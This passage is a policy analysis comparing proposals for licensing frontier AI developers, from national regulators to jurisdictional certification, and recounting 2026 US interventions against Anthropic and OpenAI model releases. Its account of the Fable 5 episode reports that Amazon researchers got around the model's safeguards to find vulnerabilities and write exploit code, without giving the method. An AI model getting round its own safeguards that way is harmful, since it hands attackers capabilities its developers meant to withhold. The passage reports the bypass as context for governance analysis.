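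The proposal is much less definite outside the United States. Axios grouped Amodei with Altman and Hassabis as wanting Washington to set the terms for a body with international reach. But the blocking power would belong to an American agency, and Axios describes no power for an international body to license foreign developers. The clearest demand abroad from Amodei's company, Anthropic, was for tighter export controls on chips, which Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. Such controls can hold back a company because of its location, however carefully it behaves.

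The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for global cooperation at the United Nations in September. They warned that people might lose control of AI systems or that the systems might fall into the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). But of the company plans, Hassabis's and Amodei's come closest to creating an actual power of refusal, and both put that power in Washington.

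The events of that summer help explain why. The administration issued its order against Anthropic's models without established rules or procedures, and Hassabis told Axios that it had been "a bit of a wake-up call". OpenAI then agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and released it publicly only after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department. A domestic regulator could give the companies clear rules sooner than a treaty could. All three companies also have the staff to handle a complicated process, which is one reason critics suspect regulatory capture.

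### Licenses from national regulators

Campaigners and researchers outside the companies have proposed stricter controls on training. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the London campaign group ControlAI, would require three kinds of license. Developers would need one before training a model above a computation threshold. Operators of large data centers would need another to provide the computing. A third would cover applications, so approval to train a model would not automatically allow every later use or extension of it.

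Under ControlAI's plan, national regulators would issue actual licenses and could refuse a training run before the model existed, whereas release tests apply only once there is a model to test. The plan would also add an international system, including a jointly run laboratory for the most advanced work. No company could qualify to do that work on its own, however good its safety record, so at the highest level the plan is closer to an international monopoly than to a company tier.

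The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommended in their review of earlier proposals, relies on audits. Above its computation threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the developer governs itself, so two of the three audits concern the company more than the model.

How the treaty would regulate companies depends on how its network of AI safety institutes would decide to pause a project. If the institutes voted together on whether an American company must stop, they would form an international regulator with direct power over companies. If each institute made the final decision about companies in its own country, the treaty would be a way to harmonize national regulation. The first version would be stronger, but it would require the US government to let foreign officials halt an American training run. Even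 that version would let the institutes pause projects without requiring companies to hold a license.

*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, would leave the existing companies in place. They would train their models in monitored data centers under a disputed transparency rule, and each country would regulate its own companies. Monitoring could give other countries some assurance about what happens in the data centers without requiring them to approve each developer. But a new company would still depend on its own government's decision, and governments could decide differently about two equally careful developers.

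### Belfield's chip agreement

Under Belfield's 2024 proposal, national governments would license large training runs, requiring risk assessments and approval before training. An International AI Agency would check whether each country's regulation met a common standard. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced AI chips.

The agreement's international decision is about the country, although the term "licensed entities" suggests a tier for companies. A company in a certified country could get the chips if it also satisfied the rules for licensed entities, while an equally careful company in an uncertified country could not. The International AI Organization that Robert Trager and co-authors proposed has much the same division of labor.

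Cutting off access to chips is a better penalty than cutting off access to finished models, because a developer that trains its own models doesn't need OpenAI's but would struggle without advanced chips. But this penalty affects every developer in a country for the government's failure to regulate. It also takes time to work, because a country that loses its certification keeps the chips it already has.

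All these plans need some way to check what developers do. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that frontier developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, this removes the objection that a licensing body couldn't tell whether a company was keeping its conditions. Such verification would help a treaty that certifies countries just as much, since someone must also check whether a country's regulator is doing its job.

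### The proposals compared

The table leaves out Martin and Kelly, whose argument about verification does not by itself determine who should hold a permission.

| Proposal | Who decides | What needs approval | Threshold | Nationality condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An international authority | Perhaps training; certainly some deployment | Capability or computing, no number | None | None given |
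| Altman, 2026 | A US-led forum for countries; no auditor named for companies | Access to advanced systems | None given | Company must be in a member country | Loss of access |
| Hassabis, 2026 | A US standards body | Release of a model, once tests become compulsory | Benchmark scores | None, but the body is American | Exclusion from the US market |
| Amodei, 2026 | A US federal agency | Release of a model | Powerful frontier models | None reported | Agency blocks the release |
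| ControlAI, 2024 | National regulators | Training, computing and applications | Mainly computation | Depends on the regulator | No license, no work |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | A network of national institutes | Continued development, subject to audits | Computation | None in the threshold | Pause |
| Belfield, 2024 | An international agency for countries; national regulators for companies | Large training runs and advanced chips | Computation and type of chip | Country must have certified regulation | No chip imports |
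| *Plan A*, 2026 | Each country, for its own companies | Training in monitored data centers | Not a company test | Company answers to its own country | Left to each country |

None of the eight proposals clearly has an international body license companies to do frontier work. OpenAI's 2023 statement comes closest, because its authority would deal directly with any developer above the threshold, whatever its nationality. It would create a tier of licensed companies if it explicitly required developers to get permission before training. Altman's later forum might certify companies directly if the forum itself did the auditing, but the certificate would be for access and would depend on the company's country.

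OpenAI's published plans moved away from licensing companies between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 authority would have applied one threshold to every developer, while the 2026 forum would begin with governments and reward companies in compliant countries. The change makes the plan more appealing at a G7 lunch, where governments were the ones worried about losing access. It also means that none of these eight proposals describes a full company tier in detail.

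## The argument for certifying countries and leaving companies to national regulators

Supporters of certifying countries can cite a more detailed plan. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". Governments would license their own companies, and the IAIO would check the governments. Most of the twelve authors worked at universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

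The plan covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defense or intelligence. This exemption is large, but the authors expected the serious risks to appear first in private companies, which were investing the most. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. The authors also thought military agreements would take much longer.

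### From a common standard to a closed border

Countries would first agree on minimum standards, with advice from companies and national regulators. The authors don't specify the standards and assume that enough governments will eventually agree on some. A few major countries might be enough to start, according to a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

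Each government would then have to license frontier work at home. The authors sketch one version, with three kinds of license:

- **Models.** A developer would need a license for any model that took more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations. It would describe the data, training method and hardware to its national regulator before it began.
- **Companies.** A company that trained models above some amount of computation would need a license of its own, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance.
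- **Data centers.** An operator with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would need a license. It could not sell computing to unlicensed companies or projects, and would have to report customers who trained frontier models.

So the plan does include company licenses, but only from national regulators.

The example threshold of 10^24 operations is already low. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times as many. Epoch AI has also identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25. The authors expected regulators to adjust the number, and other plans use higher ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four set thresholds. Two of those would start licensing or monitoring at 10^25 operations.

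Simply raising the threshold as the biggest runs grow would be a mistake. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

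After a government had set up its licensing system, the IAIO would audit the country to check whether its law contained the agreed standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. The IAIO would certify countries that passed.

Certified countries would then refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips and models to them. Under this arrangement, called conditional market access, AI products or chips can cross a border only if their maker, or its country, meets the agreed standard. A certified country would be eligible for chips, but an exporting government might still refuse to supply them for other reasons.

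The import ban is broad. If a carmaker used a model from an uncertified country to write its braking software, certified countries would have to turn the car away, but no customs officer could tell this by looking at it. The authors admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export control systems to develop further to deal with it. The limits on chips look much more practical, though people evade them too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

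### Why countries would enforce the limits

Trade bans create a free-rider problem. They cost money to the countries that impose them, so each government would prefer to leave enforcement to others. Suppose Brazil, Japan and Canada are certified and an uncertified country sells excellent, cheap AI. Brazil would do best if it kept buying while Japan and Canada refused. Japan and Canada have the same incentive, and if all three act on it, nobody enforces the ban.

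Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification. If Brazil kept buying the cheap AI, it would then lose its own certificate, and Japan and Canada would have to close their markets to Brazilian AI. Brazilian companies that export to those countries would therefore want their government to keep the ban. Governments that wanted to stop enforcing would have to agree to change the rules, so the difficulty of collective action would now help enforcement.

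The arrangement only works while the certified markets are worth more than the forbidden one. The authors warn that if a key country left, others might leave too or drop the condition, and that a few departures might be enough to end the arrangement.

The absence of the United States would matter most. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone there since 2022, against roughly 10 percent to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The United States would also probably fail its first audit. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found no federal law or regulation that applied to large language models as of October 2025. The voluntary review that the White House set up in June 2026 would not fill that gap.

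If other countries applied the rule strictly, they would have to shut out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because Congress had not passed a licensing law. Few governments would do that. Under a standard for companies, they could at least admit the American developers that met it, even if Congress had not passed a law.

### Audits of aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls

The IAIO would copy three existing systems, which Trager and colleagues described as they stood in 2023. In each, an international body reviews governments, and other governments or businesses act on the results.

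The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how each member country supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic. It publishes the results but cannot ground airlines, so enforcement depends on the countries that airlines want to fly to. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment of a country's oversight and can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States if the oversight does not meet ICAO standards. Chinese law recognizes foreign crew licenses only if the requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's.

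ICAO also helps countries that don't meet its standards. After it found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country fixed the problem. Similar help with AI would matter a good deal to governments that have never regulated a frontier developer.

The International Maritime Organization audits governments' oversight of shipping in a similar way. Ports can detain or refuse ships from a country that falls below the organization's standards, and a ship that has called at a substandard port may face expensive inspections at the next one. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up, reviews controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. It assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as a country's laws, and it puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list.

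The authors note that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. The authors also cite the share of countries complying with the task force's 40 recommendations, which rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This is decent evidence that lists and audits can get governments to change their rules, but it doesn't show that there is less money laundering, which the authors acknowledge is difficult to measure.

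AI is a harder case than any of these. A plane has to land and a ship has to dock, which gives the receiving country a chance to refuse it. Money can cross a border electronically, but it usually passes through a regulated bank at each end. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not deal with any regulated business.

### Why leave companies to their own governments

One reason to certify countries is that it protects their sovereignty. Each country could choose its own kind of regulator as long as the result met the standard, and no foreign official could stop one of its companies. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an international AI organization, predicted that states would at first be reluctant to give such a body authority over such a sensitive subject, but it also concluded that a body with binding powers would regulate better. Governments'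 advisers still try to avoid choosing between sovereignty and better regulation. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), for example, proposes making national rules work together while "preserving national sovereignty".

The sovereignty might have little practical value for a small country, which could refuse certification in theory but would lose access to chips and most of its customers. The authors also suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those countries would have more say over a standard that everyone else had to meet. Partly for this reason, they want non-frontier states on the board too.

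#### Keeping company secrets at home

The need for secrecy is a stronger argument for certification. To test a frontier model properly, inspectors may need to see its internal parameters, its training environment and the methods behind it. An international team might pass those methods to a rival company or government, as historians believe some states used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, the national regulator would act as a "firewall". For example, American officials would inspect American companies, and the IAIO would inspect the officials' work.

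The firewall would also hide information the IAIO needs to set a sensible computation threshold, namely how much developers can now do with a given amount of computation. If one company found a way to train models ten times as efficiently, its government would be reluctant to tell an international committee. The paper notes that regulators could estimate efficiency from computation totals and test scores without learning the algorithms.

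Companies usually keep the computation totals secret as well. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 was voluntary, and McCandlish said it would hurt the company competitively. On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model can compress text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and observed that laboratories rarely share such data. An international standard should not depend on voluntary disclosure, so certification would probably have to require governments to collect the figures and pass on at least a summary.

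The IAEA has some experience with this problem. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it began using intelligence from member states. It limited which staff could see the material and made them sign nondisclosure agreements. Governments could also brief the director general privately. The IAIO could do the same, although the authors expect countries at the frontier to withhold some information anyway.

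#### Acting quickly

A national agency can also act faster than an international one. The paper contrasts national agencies with the IAEA, which refers violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. A national agency could suspend a license the same day.

If the national regulator chose not to act, however, the IAIO's remedy would be to withdraw the whole country's certificate, which would hurt thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong. That decision would take months of argument. Countries handle this better in aviation, where they can restrict flights to a single airport. When a Russian airliner crashed after leaving Sharm el Sheikh, Egypt, in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from that airport without waiting for ICAO to act. Certified countries could similarly suspend imports from one developer or data center,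 but then they would be judging companies themselves.

### Countries that attract developers with weak rules

National regulation on its own gives companies a reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest, which Faveri and colleagues call "regulatory venue shopping". Shipowners have done this for decades by registering vessels in countries where they have few other ties, such as Panama and Liberia. Governments may then weaken their rules to compete for the business. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) gives this "race to the bottom" as one reason for certifying jurisdictions.

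Certification deals quite well with developers that move to a country with no rules, since they would lose their customers in certified markets and their supply of new chips. It would do less to stop a country from passing an impressive law and hardly enforcing it. Auditors can easily miss this if they rely on documents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, grades AI governance from S, the best, down to D. Its top grade for rules on AI agents requires regulatory action as well as several kinds of safeguard, but policy arrangements specific to agents are enough for a B. IAIO auditors would need to find out how many applications the regulator had refused, and perhaps examine some of its decisions in detail.

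Countries could also compete for companies by regulating them as lightly as certification allowed. A company license from an international body would remove most of the reason to look for a lenient country, because the company would face the same test everywhere.

#### A regulator with one important company

An otherwise strict regulator may be lenient with a company its government depends on. If a country has only one frontier developer, revoking that developer's license would end the national frontier program, and both the company and the minister who appointed the regulator would know this. Government ownership, such as the stake in OpenAI that the US government discussed in 2026, could make this problem worse.

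Certifying countries gives other businesses a reason to object when their national regulator protects an AI developer. Banks and carmakers that needed foreign AI markets could lose them if their country were decertified. This pressure might well work in a medium-sized country, but it is much less likely to work in the United States or China, because other governments would hesitate to decertify either one and both would probably sit on the IAIO's board.

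An international licensing body would be less attached to any one company than a national regulator. But it would still need the home government's cooperation to get inspectors into the building, so that government's attachment to the company would remain a problem.

### When a government asks the IAIO to inspect

Many countries could not afford a technical regulator for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that the IAIO monitor companies directly if the government responsible for them asks it to. The IAIO would supply the experts and secure computer systems, and the government would impose any penalties. The country would not have to build an agency and keep it up to date, and certifying the country might also cost the IAIO less.

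In those countries the plan would come close to a company tier, because an international team would test each company against one standard. The government would still issue the license, but it would find it awkward to ignore a judgment it had requested from the IAIO.

The authors quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its work to elevator inspections. A sign saying the building's owner had done the inspection would be less convincing. They use this comparison to recommend international inspection to smaller states, but it applies at least as well to the United States, whose officials would be inspecting the country's most valuable companies. Leading states could make outside monitoring a condition of trade, which the authors mention but expect to be controversial. Without that condition, a developer in Ghana might have international inspectors while OpenAI had only domestic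 ones. The nuclear treaty has a similar imbalance, since it requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons.

### Careful companies in uncertified countries

Suppose a developer in Nigeria has excellent security and publishes its test results, but Nigeria has no AI regulator. The developer cannot ask the IAIO to monitor it, because only a government can make that request.

Apart from lobbying its government or moving, the Nigerian company could train its models abroad. In one passage, the authors say that import rules would require AI to be "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction". Under that rule, the company could rent a licensed data center in Norway, get a license from the Norwegian regulator and sell its model in certified markets. Elsewhere they describe a stricter rule that requires the whole supply chain to be in certified countries, which the company would still fail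 even if it trained its models in Norway. The looser rule seems fairer, but careless companies could use it too if the Norwegian regulator checked only the training run and not their conduct at home.

The exclusion might also create a legal problem. World Trade Organization rules allow trade restrictions for safety and security, but a restriction may have to pass a "necessity test", which depends partly on whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The IAIO's proposers think trade limits based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they worked. Nigeria could reply that certified countries should check its developer individually instead of banning it. The IAIO's monitoring service would help Nigeria's case because it would show that an international body can inspect companies.

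The authors discuss alternatives such as an IAEA-style inspectorate, international research bodies and a club of like-minded countries, but not an international license for companies. A club would be quicker to set up and its members would share more information, but countries outside it would have less reason to respect its rules. The authors do describe company certification in forestry, where more than forty organizations audit businesses against the Forest Stewardship Council's standards and a separate body checks the auditors. The scheme is voluntary, so a logger without a certificate can still sell wood, usually for less.

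Aviation has combined the two approaches. In 2009 the European Union banned Kazakhstan's airlines because of weak government oversight, but it let one of them, Air Astana, keep flying to Europe under restrictions. An AI agreement could make a similar exception by letting a company in an uncertified country apply to the IAIO directly. The company would have to pay for the inspections and accept exclusion from certified markets as the penalty for breaking the rules, because its own government might not impose one. Governments that wanted the trade ban to pressure Nigeria would dislike this exception, since Nigeria's best developer would no longer have much reason to lobby for a regulator.

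## How an international rule binds a company, and how far its home state controls it

An exception for careful companies in uncertified countries would work only if a company could answer to an international body without interference from its own government. A company tier relies on the same assumption for every frontier developer. The law partly supports this assumption, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a leading developer's newest models off the market with one letter.

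### Three routes from an international rule to a company

An international rule can apply to a company through a national law that a treaty requires, a contract with an international body, or a pledge the company signs. These differ mainly in who can punish a company that breaks the rule.

| Route | What binds the company | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| National law required by a treaty | Its own country's statute | The national regulator and courts. Other states can complain only to the government. |
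| Contract with an international body | The terms it accepted | The body, by withholding what it provides, or an arbitrator |
| Pledge | Its own word, unless some law refers to the pledge | Customers, investors and the press |

#### The duty to supervise in space

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to pass laws for their own factories. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is stricter. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private companies. Under the compromise, companies may operate in space, but they need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state, which also bears international responsibility for what they do there.

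International law does not normally hold a government responsible for everything its companies do, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes it responsible for their activities in space. If a private American satellite operator broke the treaty, other countries could treat the breach as the US government's own. Only the United States could punish the operator. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to authorize four very small satellites from Swarm Technologies, a Californian startup, because they might be hard to track. Swarm launched them the next month anyway, on an Indian rocket. No international body had any power over Swarm, but the commission made it pay $900,000.

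A similar clause for AI would give the United States and China a good reason to watch their developers closely. It would also tie each developer more tightly to its home state, which is awkward for a tier that licenses companies instead of ranking states. Article VI also lets a state refuse authorization, whereas a company tier would need a way for a rejected applicant to enforce its right to a license.

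Investment treaties offer a partial model, because many of them let a company take a government to international arbitration. But they generally protect foreign investors, and under the 1965 convention that governs many of these cases, a company normally cannot bring a claim against its own country. An American developer could perhaps use such a procedure against France, but it would have more need of one against the United States.

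#### Contracts with an international body

An international organization can sign contracts with companies, as the International Seabed Authority does with deep-sea miners. It can also punish companies directly. Firms that bid for work on World Bank projects accept the Bank's rules against fraud and corruption, and the Bank can bar them from future work if they break those rules. In 2013 it barred a subsidiary of the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin, along with more than 100 affiliates, for ten years over misconduct connected with a bridge in Bangladesh. A criminal case in Canada over the same bridge failed in 2017, but the Bank's ban did not depend on it.

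The World Bank's power over engineering firms is good evidence that a company can answer to an international body separately from its home state. However, the Bank has that power because it controls money the firms want. An AI licensing body would start with nothing that OpenAI or Google needs. National governments control chips, electricity and access to customers, and they would have to withhold these on the body's behalf.

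The contract could also send disputes to arbitration. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires national courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with some exceptions. A licensing body could therefore try to collect a penalty from a developer's assets in Ireland or Singapore if American courts refused to help. Stopping a training run is harder, because somebody has to be able to enter the data center and turn off the computers.

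A contract also binds only those who sign it, so it can set conditions for licensed companies but cannot bar everyone else from frontier work. A company tier needs both, and the prohibition has to come from national law.

The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act applies directly to companies, and the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states gave the EU such powers over decades of integration, and national authorities still have to collect the fine if a company refuses to pay. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept anything similar soon.

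### Pledges that companies have signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They came from several countries, including the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

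The pledge's content was close to the standard a company tier would need, since it set the same requirements for companies from every country. But each company set its own limits, and nobody could penalize a company that ignored them. METR later counted twelve companies with published policies. If that count was complete, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish one.

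*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each walked back or worked around their own published safety commitments over the previous two years. It attributed this to the lack of any external standard that might have stopped them.

The main American pledge dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump hosted company leaders at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, listed the same six as signatories of the "White House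 Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump published that day and which is apparently the same pact. A morally binding pledge may influence a company that cares about its reputation or the president's goodwill, but a regulator cannot enforce it.

In November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies can therefore sign a pledge alongside states, but not a treaty under the Vienna Convention.

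A law can later make a voluntary promise enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a modest amount for companies of this size, but the law gives California more power over a developer's published promises than the governments at Seoul had.

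### The US interventions of June and July 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June was supposed to create a voluntary system. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government early access and work with it to select the first outside users. The government intervened ten days after the order, before the test existed.

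#### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of partners to use in defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

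At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

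Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected publicly that the ban was delaying legitimate defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

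Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a law to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license to export something. Lawfare explained that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

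So for 18 days the United States had a real licensing requirement for a frontier model, though for its export and not its development. Its legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two main weaknesses in it:

- **The users.** Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered foreigners from everywhere.
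- **The export.** Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, never its weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could train a copy of the model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that people can also reverse engineer ordinary software, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

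#### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce let a small group of approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

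Anthropic had to make three promises as well, according to a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

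Some of this resembles the Seoul commitments on paper, but a government that had just shut down the company's best models could do so again if the company broke its commitments.

#### The request to OpenAI

The government dealt with OpenAI more informally. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

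OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that access would go to 20 partners at first, and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving it "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the arrangement was a short-term step and should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

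CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quoted a White House official who denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

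The official was right about the executive order, which authorizes no compulsory licensing. But OpenAI held back its main product for about two weeks at the government's request, soon after the government shut down a competitor's. Fear of similar treatment may not fully explain the delay, since Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release before the Anthropic order. Still, ARI's description of the two episodes as a de facto licensing scheme seems fair. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions.

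#### What an international inspector could have done

Both interventions concerned access to finished models, so they do not show that the US government would stop a training run. Barring a developer's foreign employees from its best model would still disrupt its research.

The Anthropic order would also have disrupted international supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and its British staff were foreign nationals under the order. Commerce's definition also covers organizations incorporated outside the United States. An international licensing body would therefore have lost access to the model along with everyone else, just when an independent opinion on the safeguards would have been most useful. A treaty could exempt inspectors from export controls, and any serious company tier would need this exemption.

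### The Chinese government's hold on its developers

China's government controls releases in a more routine way. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if those services can influence public opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules do not apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so they regulate training much less than release.

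Beijing has other ways to influence a developer:

- **Ownership.** In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.
- **Chips.** The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.
- **Staff.** The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.
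- **Intelligence work.** A 2017 law requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

Moving abroad does not necessarily end this influence. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. If a company tier let developers choose their licensing country, a developer that left China might still have to satisfy the Chinese government.

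Chinese companies can take part in international pledges. Zhipu AI signed one at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments at home through a government-linked industry alliance. Outsiders can't easily tell how free these companies would be to defy Beijing on behalf of an international body. Anthropic published its objections to the American order on the day it arrived, and another company took the US government to court. Chinese developers rarely do either, so outsiders see fewer of their disputes with the government.

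Beijing's control is weaker in one respect, because China's leading developers often publish their models' weights. Washington could withdraw Fable because people used it through Anthropic's own service. Beijing could not recall a model once its weights were published, so it would have to act before then. Washington also could not have withdrawn Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the disputed exploit in Anthropic's tests.

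### When the home state overrides the treaty or leaves it

A treaty could require governments not to obstruct licensed companies. Governments would almost certainly want an exception for national security, and they tend to read such exceptions broadly. The main world trade agreement has one, which the United States used to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminum. World Trade Organization panels ruled in December 2022 that the exception did not apply. The US government rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs.

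A government can also leave a treaty. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or all the other members consent. Without an exit clause or that consent, a state may leave only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up and starting to build a data center. The fastest frontier data center so far took around four months to build, so members would have time to leave before the outsider finished. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements that earlier researchers studied had shorter notice periods.

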